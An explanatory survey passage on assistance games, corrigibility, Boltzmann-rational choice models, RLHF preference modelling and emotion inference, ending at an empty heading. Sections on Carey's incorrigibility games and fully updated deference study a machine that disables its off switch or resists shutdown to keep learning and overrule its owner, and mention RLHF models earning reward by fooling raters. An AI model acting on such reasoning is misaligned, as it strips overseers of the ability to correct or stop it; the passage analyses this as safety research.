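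Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that last conclusion is reasonable in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the child can't judge how well it is driving. But the same calculation would lead a machine to ignore a competent adult if it was wrongly certain about what she wanted.

They also considered a person who rarely errs when much is at stake and often errs when little is, a version of Boltzmann rationality. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of its other two options is

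Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value to her rises. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the machine is very uncertain and her decisions track her interests closely. It is least attractive when the machine already expects a large gain or loss and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that bell curves and this kind of error are typically unrealistic assumptions. It allows for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

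Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easy to correct but of little use, because it ignores good information about what its owner wants. The loss of usefulness is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident machine is harder to stop when it is wrong, though it is more useful when it happens to be right.

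### What if the machine's starting assumptions are wrong?

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats corrigibility as a research direction in its own right, and cites work by Ryan Carey showing that uncertainty about the reward function doesn't guarantee it. The shop's machine defers because it believes the owner's verdict is informative. If its prior gave bad orders a probability of zero, no veto could raise that probability, and the machine would attribute every veto to human error.

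Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a series of games to show how much damage such mistakes could do. In the simplest, the machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the person, who knows which is true, recommends an action. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she recommends. In 5 per cent of games, the error occurs and θ is 1, so she loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected value.

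An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because it wrongly calculates that shutting down would forfeit a large reward. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the states in which the switch works. The programmers could also reward the machine for shutting down, but if the reward is large, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the machine would otherwise expect to earn, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch makes the machine avoid it.

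Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a check for faulty models in 2017. For a trial period, the machine does as the person says and tests whether its model predicts her instructions. If the predictions are poor, it obeys her from then on. Carey replied that the check could also rest on a faulty model. Suppose the machine records two of her actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It will predict her perfectly throughout the trial and then always choose the bad one.

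None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes the machine's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. But Carey, whose research the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported, points out that people want an off switch for when the rest of the system has gone wrong. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that the machine has no incentive to disable. He thinks this system could probably be described as an assistance game, so he is criticising reliance on uncertainty alone, not the whole framework.

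### What if the machine has learned all it can?

Carey's games depend on errors, but MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has a more general argument against relying on uncertainty, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's attempt to persuade Russell's Berkeley centre that its agenda won't work. In the essay's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but this uncertainty doesn't make it reconsider the paperclips.

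In the shop example, the machine defers to the owner because she has information it lacks. Suppose it could find out for itself whether the umbrellas will sell, with a probability q of getting the answer wrong. It could then disable its off switch, do the research and act on the result, which would be worth 20 − 35q. Deferring to her is worth 20 − 35p. When q is smaller than p, the machine does better by its own calculation if it disables the switch. It might still ask for her opinion, but only as one more piece of evidence.

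If the machine expects to reach this point in a year, it also has a reason to prevent her from switching it off today, since it can't use what it learns if it is off. And if it concludes that no evidence can resolve some of its uncertainty, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as it would on a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. The machine in their game learns only from the person's decision about the switch, and they say that other sources of information might give it an incentive to disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

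Defenders of assistance games can reply that if q really is smaller than p, the owner is better off when the machine overrules her, because she will lose less money on umbrellas. People want correctable machines because machines may misunderstand them, and a machine that has correctly learned what they want no longer poses that danger. The owner may also know facts that the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function could choose a disastrous plan because it lacks a crucial fact that the person knows.

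Critics answer that the machine estimates q with its own model. If the model is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too, and the machine will be most reluctant to defer when its owner most needs it to. In this form, the objection resembles Carey's. The ambiguity of IRL makes the objection harder to dismiss, because a machine could learn everything that someone's behaviour reveals and still be wrong.

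Defenders of assistance games are right that deference has no value in itself, but uncertainty can't protect people from a bad prior, as the critics argue. An assistance game gives a machine good reasons to accept correction while it still has a lot to learn from the people correcting it. Once it has little left to learn, safety depends on whether its assumptions lead it to the right answer, or on a separate safeguard such as Carey's module.

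### Teaching and reading between the lines

Someone has to solve the assistance game before a machine can help people in this way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) starts from how people teach one another. A teacher chooses examples by considering how the learner will probably interpret them, and the learner takes into account that the teacher chose them for a reason. Similarly, if a colleague says that she has read some of a report, her listener infers that she hasn't read all of it, because otherwise she would have said so. Psychologists call the teacher's reasoning pedagogic and the listener's reasoning pragmatic.

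Fisac and colleagues looked for a pair of policies in which the person's choices are informative given how the machine interprets them, and the machine's interpretation is correct given how she chooses. This consistency requirement ends the regress in which each side guesses what the other is guessing. They tested the approach in a simulated kitchen where a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using IRL fails to work out what she wants. Their pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps her make soup.

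The pragmatic method produced the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for IRL, when there were four recipes to distinguish and the simulated person was fairly reliable. The rates were 29 and 24 per cent when the person was very erratic. The simulated people chose exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed they would, so these results measure how well the method works when its model of people is right.

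Consistency alone doesn't determine what an action means. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, matching the colours is natural, but the opposite convention is just as consistent. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the natural one. Their method is still too slow for large games.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a machine can solve quickly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and each have one more block to place. The person moves first and wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

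Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. She puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes that she is ignoring it, then someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly make this move, and someone who wanted the tall one would make it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. Whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below one third, she cannot get it with any move, even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational.

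A pragmatic robot assumes that she has thought about how it will respond. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt about her goal, whereas a block at the side might mislead the robot. So if she puts it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape and puts its own block there too, no matter how unlikely it thought that shape was beforehand.

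Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single round of such reasoning produces the best joint policy whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. The paperclip game doesn't meet the second condition, because a person with a θ of 0.49 has to give up a little to make herself understood.

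The proof also assumes perfectly rational players. In the block game, the advantage of sending the right signal can be extremely small, and a person who occasionally makes mistakes might not act on it. Other researchers warn that a pragmatic machine will misinterpret people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even then, it responds more to what people do than a machine that sticks to its first guess, and so gives them more control. They tested the method on simulated block-building, so their results don't show how often real people would find the machine's interpretation natural.

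### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, 2025) describes the largest test so far, which involves real people. An assistant helps a player build a house out of blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the player knows which house she wants. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1 point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, and more than 20,000 possible actions.

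They first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on its own. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. It had so little information about the house that most of its early attempts lost points, and its reward also depended on what the human player did, which made it hard to tell which of its actions had helped. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the player's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to compare possible moves.

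In tests on new houses, a simulated builder working alone completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions. With an AssistanceZero assistant, the two together completed 80 per cent, and the builder needed 158 actions. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it much more helpful than one trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant had learned to treat corrections as evidence about the goal. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

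Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF with assistance games for training language models. They argue that RLHF rewards a model for whatever raters approve of, which lets it earn reward by fooling them, and that it gives the model little reason to ask what a user means. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal. But this training works only if the training environment contains goals to score the machine against. In Minecraft, the goal is a complete plan of a house, and a computer can count the wrong blocks, but nobody has a comparable plan of what a patient wants from her doctor or a student from a tutor.

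The experiment also left out part of the original game, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant to respond to a fixed model of human behaviour instead of solving for the best joint policy. They therefore needed a realistic model of human players, and the most useful models combined planning with imitation of real people.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a person and a machine can do if they start without any shared understanding and play many times. In each round the person observes her current θ and acts. The machine sees her action but not θ, responds, and then sees the reward they both receive.

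There are far too many joint policies to try in turn. Ten possible values of θ and ten actions for each player give 10²⁰ of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. The total shortfall from that target over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the machine, the total shortfall grows only as √T, so four times as many rounds halve the average.

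They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP = NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is false. This limit comes from the hardest games, so it doesn't contradict the much better results for block-building and other games with a helpful structure.

The guarantees allow θ to change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so they don't cover a machine whose actions influence what the person will want later. They also require the person to run her own algorithm, which calculates a good joint policy from the history of her preferences, and to play her part in that policy. People choose less systematically than that, and a machine that learns from their choices needs a model of how they actually make them.

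## Turning choices into evidence with a model of noisy rationality

An observer who assumed that the woman always picks the worse option would have concluded from her walk that she liked the near café better. What an observer can infer about rewards from behaviour depends on the behavioural model. For single choices, this model is a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice under each possible reward function.

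If a choice model assumes perfect optimality, a single slip can distort the rewards inferred from it. Suppose the woman usually walks to the far café but one day absent-mindedly stops at the near one. Only rewards that are equal for the two cafés fit both days. Boltzmann rationality allows for slips by making better options more probable but not certain. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

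### The Boltzmann formula

If each option has a utility u, the probability that a person chooses a particular option is

P(option) = exp(β × u(option)) / (the sum of exp(β × u) over all the options)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose a cyclist can ride to work along the river, with a utility of 2, or along the main road, with a utility of 1. At β = 1, the river has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and the road has a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. She takes the river 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent, of the time. At β = 3 she takes it 95 per cent of the time. At β = 0 she takes each route half the time, and as β grows without limit, the share of trips she makes by the river approaches 100 per cent.

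Her choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility. If she takes the river 95 per cent of the time, that product is about 3. She may be careful and have a mild preference (β = 3 and a difference of 1), or careless and have a strong one (β = 0.5 and a difference of 6). As Pitis puts it, claims about the right value of β are empty until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards.

This is harmless as long as β stays the same. If the cyclist prefers the river to the road 73 per cent of the time and the road to a motorway bridge 95 per cent of the time, the second preference is about three times as strong as the first, whatever β is. But she may be more careless when she is tired, and a machine that assumes a constant β will mistake her carelessness for weak preferences.

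### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If a diner chooses soup twice as often as salad when those are the only dishes, she should still do so when the menu also has a pie. This is Luce's axiom, or independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies that each option has a weight and that people choose each option in proportion to its weight.

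To derive the exponential from there, Pitis also assumes that the odds depend only on the difference in utility. Let ψ(d) be the odds for a difference of d. If soup is 1 better than salad and salad is 1 better than pie, the odds of soup over pie are the odds of soup over salad multiplied by the odds of salad over pie, so ψ(2) = ψ(1) × ψ(1). In general, ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) × ψ(b) for any two differences a and b, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because with only two, any curve that rises with the difference would satisfy the assumptions.

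Luce was trying to describe how people choose. Pitis offers his theorem as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, so his proof gives no reason to think that people obey the axiom.

A second justification uses the maximum-entropy rule that Ziebart applied to routes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one that spreads probability most evenly. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The cyclist's average shortfall is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3.

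The third justification is that thinking takes effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun on an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and spends energy finding out which is best. In their model, the agent uses more energy the further its choices move from an even split, and less when β is higher. If the cyclist tosses a coin, she uses no energy and can expect a utility of 1.5. Always taking the river brings 2, but at β = 1 thinking takes away 0.69, leaving 1.31. Taking the river 73 per cent of the time brings 1.73, minus 0.11 for thinking. The resulting 1.62 is the most she can achieve, so on this account her lapses are sensible because they save effort.

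### Mistakes or changing tastes?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe random-utility models as an equally intuitive alternative, and market researchers use them widely. These models place the randomness in the utilities. A person always chooses what is best for her at that moment, but how much she values each option varies. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dinner recipes. Each recipe's appeal to a diner is a basic amount plus a random amount particular to her, and she cooks the recipe with the highest total.

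If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the diners' choices match the Boltzmann formula exactly. John Yellott proved in 1977 that when there are three or more options, no other independent noise of this kind produces choices that satisfy Luce's axiom.

The same percentages can therefore call for different help. If the cyclist takes the main road 27 per cent of the time by mistake, a machine that plans her route should always send her along the river. If she prefers the road on those mornings, perhaps because the river path is muddy, always sending her along the river would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. To tell which is the case, the machine would have to check whether her choices vary with something like the weather, or ask her.

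### Treating other behaviour as a choice

The formula needs a set of options, but people don't always pick from a list. They also show a robot how to do something, push its arm, switch it off or tell it what to do. Jeon and colleagues handle all of these with what they call reward-rational choice. The designer first identifies the options the person had, including those she didn't choose, and then decides which robot behaviour each option stands for. The second step is needed because the reward function assigns values to what the robot does, not to sentences or button presses.

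| What the person does | The options she had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every path she could have shown | That path |
| Compares two paths | The two paths | That path |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to match the push |
| Uses the off switch | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
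| Gives an instruction | The instructions she might have given | Any path that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is heading for a half-finished jigsaw on the floor, and its owner switches it off. The off-switch game was about whether a machine would allow this, but the machine can also learn from it. Her choice set is {switch it off, do nothing}. Switching it off stands for stopping short of the jigsaw, which is worth 0. Doing nothing stands for driving over it, which is worth −4 if she cares about the jigsaw and +1 if she only wants a clean floor. At β = 1, she would switch the machine off 98 per cent of the time if she cared about the jigsaw and 27 per cent of the time if she didn't. A machine that began with a 20 per cent probability that she cares should therefore raise that probability to 48 per cent. At β = 3 it should raise it to 84 per cent,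 so how much the machine learns depends heavily on how reliable it thinks she is.

Suppose a woman tells a garden robot not to go in the water. The robot can obey by going round the pond or by staying still. Her choice set is {"don't go in the water", "stay there"}. If she wants the robot to cross the garden, going round the pond is worth 4 to her and staying put is worth 0. The first instruction allows either, so it is worth 2 on average, and the second is worth 0. At β = 1 she would give the first instruction 88 per cent of the time. If she wants the robot to stay where it is, the two behaviours swap values, so "stay there" is worth 4 and she would give the first instruction only 12 per cent of the time. A robot that started with even odds should now be 88 per cent sure that she wants it to move. It can infer this because she didn't say "stay there", much as "some of the report" implies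 "not all of it".

A machine can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person gives can also be informative. If she could have nudged the robot but switched it off instead, something was probably badly wrong. The designer has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead the machine to wrong inferences.

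### Comparing chatbot answers

RLHF applies the formula to pairs of answers. Annotators read a prompt and two answers to it, and pick the one they prefer. With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward that a neural network, called a reward model, assigns to each answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If it currently rates A 0.5 higher than B, it predicts that people will prefer A 62 per cent of the time. When an annotator picks A, training widens the gap a little, and when one picks B, it narrows the gap by more. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap settles at about 1. The reward model can't tell whether the other 27 made a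 mistake or have different tastes.

The developers then train the language model to maximize the reward for its answers minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Pitis points out that tuning both the scale of the rewards and the weight of the penalty is redundant, because only their ratio affects the result.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. As Xu and colleagues explain, the best language model for a given reward function multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. DPO uses this relationship in reverse, inferring rewards from how training has changed the probabilities. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The ratio between them has risen fourfold, so the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or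 about 0.69, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer A two to one. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the comparisons, so it still relies on the same model of how people choose.

Researchers were still making this assumption in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, Pitis listed the Bradley–Terry model among the standard uses of Boltzmann rationality. He also noted that because each comparison has only two options, Luce's axiom does not require the model's curve to be exponential, so the main theoretical argument for the formula doesn't apply where developers use it most.

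### Do people compare rewards or regrets?

When people compare clips of a robot or a game character instead of written answers, a designer also has to decide what basis they use to compare them. Designers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible.

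Suppose a traveller is five steps from a station, and each step costs 1. In one clip she takes two steps towards the station, and in the other she takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that viewers will split evenly. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

(value of the best plan from the start) − (rewards in the clip + value of the best plan from the end)

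The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because it leaves her seven steps away. With these regrets, the same formula predicts that 98 per cent of viewers will prefer the first clip. In another example from the paper, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far.

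Partial returns also leave some reward functions indistinguishable. If each of the traveller's steps had a reward of 1 instead of −1, her best plan would be never to arrive. But the partial returns of both clips would rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices would stay the same. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies. They also asked people recruited online to compare clips from a delivery game. The regret model predicted their preferences better than the partial-return model did, and the reward functions learned with it produced behaviour that served people better.

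The regret model also makes questionable assumptions. It assumes that viewers can recognise good play, which is harder in an unfamiliar game, and that they judge a winning lottery ticket to be a bad purchase, although some people would judge it by the prize. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores influencing which way they judge.

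In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why methods based on partial returns work so well even if people judge by regret. These methods end up learning how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has a value of 0 and the others are negative, so a machine that treats these values as rewards will still choose the best actions.

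Small errors can upset this. If a loop of actions totals slightly above 0, the machine can repeat it forever, and if every loop totals below 0, it will try to finish the task even when it shouldn't. In 1,080 runs with simulated preferences, treating the values as rewards performed differently from picking the action with the highest value in only 75. In 73 of those, the loops correctly predicted which approach would do better.

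The same account applies to chatbots. Developers usually train them as though each reply were a complete task, with no later conversation. That is hard to justify if annotators' ratings reflect immediate reward, but it makes sense if annotators already consider where a reply leads. A clarifying question, for example, gives a user nothing immediately but may be the best possible reply. The developers' code would be the same under either assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes the partial return as still the most common model. It also reports work from 2024 showing that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. It describes contrastive preference learning as well, which learns a policy from comparisons without first learning a reward function.

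### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom fails when options resemble one another, a problem that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In the standard illustration, a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even. Since the blue bus is as good as the red one, the Boltzmann formula gives each option a one-third share, so it wrongly predicts that she will drive less.

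The effect grows with the number of duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined 91 per cent of the probability and the one different answer 9 per cent.

A machine that learns from choices makes the same error in reverse. If the commuter drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, it will infer that she likes the car more than either bus, by log 2, or about 0.69. Xu and colleagues found this error in a reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests when it was trained on pairs, but in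 fewer than 50 per cent when it was trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the choices, about 23 per cent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30 per cent. The reward model therefore learned to score the less popular kind of answer higher. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but Xu and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur in a simplified setting with any amount of data.

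The danger is greatest for a system that shows people several suggestions and learns from the one they pick. If an email assistant offers three friendly drafts and one curt one, it could infer that its users like to be curt, even if most choose a friendly draft. The better the assistant gets at writing drafts people like, the more those drafts draw choices away from one another.

Asking people to compare only two answers at a time mostly avoids the problem, but not for every training method. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, which is meant to make a language model express each view in proportion to how many people prefer it. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a view that can be worded in ten ways, and 40 per cent prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. By their formula, the trained model expresses the more popular view only 13 per cent of the time. Because longer answers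 can be worded in more ways, they expect such methods to favour them.

### Accounting for similar options

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the problem on people and proposed a fix. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but it was 41 per cent.

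Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included. The car resembles only itself, so its weight stays at 1. Each bus resembles itself and the other bus, so its weight falls to 1/2. The predicted shares are 50 per cent for the car and 25 per cent for each bus. For the grid, LESS predicted that the share going left would stay at 47.5 per cent. The result was statistically compatible with this prediction but not with the Boltzmann one. However, only 37 people saw the extra paths, and the observed share lay between the two predictions.

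LESS requires the designer to decide what makes options similar. Colour is irrelevant to most commuters, but it matters to someone who knows that the blue bus goes to the hospital. The method had mixed results with a robot arm. When Bobu and colleagues inferred preferences from one person's demonstration, LESS generally gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann formula if the computer considered only a small sample of alternative paths. The Boltzmann formula was more consistent when they combined demonstrations from 12 people.

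An older fix is the nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It puts similar options into groups and models the choice between groups separately from the choice within each group. If the buses are perfect substitutes, the car keeps its 50 per cent. If they are as different from each other as either is from the car, the model reduces to the Boltzmann formula and each option gets a third. Settings in between give the car a share between these two, such as 41 per cent when the parameter for choosing between groups is half the one for choosing within them. Here too, somebody has to form the groups, which is much harder for chatbot answers than for buses.

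*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets a standard that any repair for RLHF could aim for. Adding an answer very close to an existing one should not significantly change the learned reward function. This is stricter than requiring the top answer to stay the same, because the rewards of all the other answers must also stay roughly the same. As of July 2026, Pitis knew of no RLHF system that used nested groups, and described building one as an open research direction.

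## How emotions enter the models

People also react to things they didn't choose. Suppose an assistant program that manages a man's calendar moves his Thursday choir practice to make room for a client. When he notices, he loses his temper and shouts at it to delete the whole calendar.

The program can treat his anger as evidence about his reward function. He is unlikely to get this upset over something trivial, so choir practice probably matters more to him than the program estimated, and the program should move it back. It can also treat the anger as a disturbance in the planner, the process that turns his reward function into behaviour. In that case his order is a poor guide to what he wants, and the program should leave the calendar alone until he calms down. Or it can treat the anger as part of what matters to him. He hates losing his temper, and he hates having his evenings rearranged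 without being consulted, so next time the program should ask first, even if it can confidently predict that he would agree.

All three readings of the outburst may be right, but a designer has to build each one into the program separately. If the program ignores everything he does while angry, it will keep the calendar but miss the information about the choir.

### Working back from a face to a desire

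Psychologists have developed detailed models of how people use one another's emotions as evidence. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, combine several of them into one causal chain. A person compares what happens to her with what she wanted and what she expected, a step psychologists call appraisal. The comparison produces an emotion, which produces actions and expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice.

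An observer can follow the chain forwards. If Bob knows that Sally wants a promotion, he will expect a glowing performance review to make her happy, and also surprised if she didn't see it coming. He can also follow it backwards, from her face to her desires. Writing b for her beliefs, d for her desires, o for the outcome, e for an emotion and x for her expression, the rule is

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × the sum over all emotions e of P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o)

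The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would make that face at that outcome. This is the same update as in Bayesian reward inference, with facial expressions in place of actions.

Suppose a robot serves a guest mushroom risotto and thinks it equally likely that she wanted it and that she didn't. She smiles. If guests smile 80 per cent of the time when they get what they wanted and 30 per cent of the time when they don't, the probability that she wanted risotto rises to

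0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Now suppose she is polite and smiles 70 per cent of the time at food she didn't want. The same smile then raises the probability only to 53 per cent. Even if each smile were independent evidence, the robot would need eight to get back above 73 per cent, and the smiles aren't independent if politeness causes them all.

### What the experiments asked people to judge

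Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people can make such inferences. They varied whether a character wanted, expected and caused an outcome. In one experiment, which Ong and colleagues describe, the character puts white powder in a colleague's coffee, the colleague lives or dies, and the character reacts, for example with surprise. Participants judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had wanted to harm her colleague. Her face may be the only clue to whether a death was an accident or a murder, since both can involve the same act. A Bayesian model closely matched the participants' judgements.

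Participants could work out what the characters wanted in all the experiments. When a character only watched the outcome, how well participants could work out her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react to just the actual outcome or also to the expected one. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) found something similar in 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative throughout, the children could tell what she wanted but not consistently what she believed.

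That is encouraging for reward inference, because a reaction can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. For instance, the woman's walks to the far café couldn't show whether she cared about finding a free table. If she looks disappointed when she finds the café full, an observer has some evidence that she cares.

But reactions also depend on expectations. Ong and colleagues asked people how someone would feel after a gamble with known prizes and probabilities. Their answers depended on both the amount won and how it compared with the gamble's average payout. They expected a shortfall to affect the player more than a gain of the same size, and a near miss to make the player feel worse. By this reasoning, a player who wins £50 on a gamble that pays £20 on average will look happier than one who wins £50 on a gamble that pays £70 on average. A machine that treated expressions as a direct measure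 of reward would infer that the first £50 was worth more. It might also infer that a woman who shows no pleasure when she drinks her favourite coffee every morning doesn't care for it.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studies a richer situation, a television game called "Split or Steal". Two players promise each other to share a pot of money, then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices, and predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief.

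The model first infers from the player's choice how much he cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what he expected his opponent to do. It then compares the outcome with his expectations and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts those comparisons into emotions, using weights learned from 554 observers. Houlihan and colleagues compared its predictions with those of 1,512 other observers, on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.854. A version that inferred nothing from the player's choice scored 0.762, and one that included only money scored 0.663. For a given pot, observers expected a player who split it to feel about as much joy as one who stole all of it, although stealing paid twice as much.

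Houlihan and colleagues set out to model people's theory of emotion, not to test its accuracy, so none of these results shows that the observers were right. They note that people make systematic mistakes about what others feel. They also cite research in which a program used people's ratings of 25 features of about 6,000 real events to pick which of 14 emotions the person concerned had reported. It was right for only 51 per cent of the events, but guessing at random would give about 7 per cent, so the features do carry a lot of information.

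### Training a machine with facial expressions

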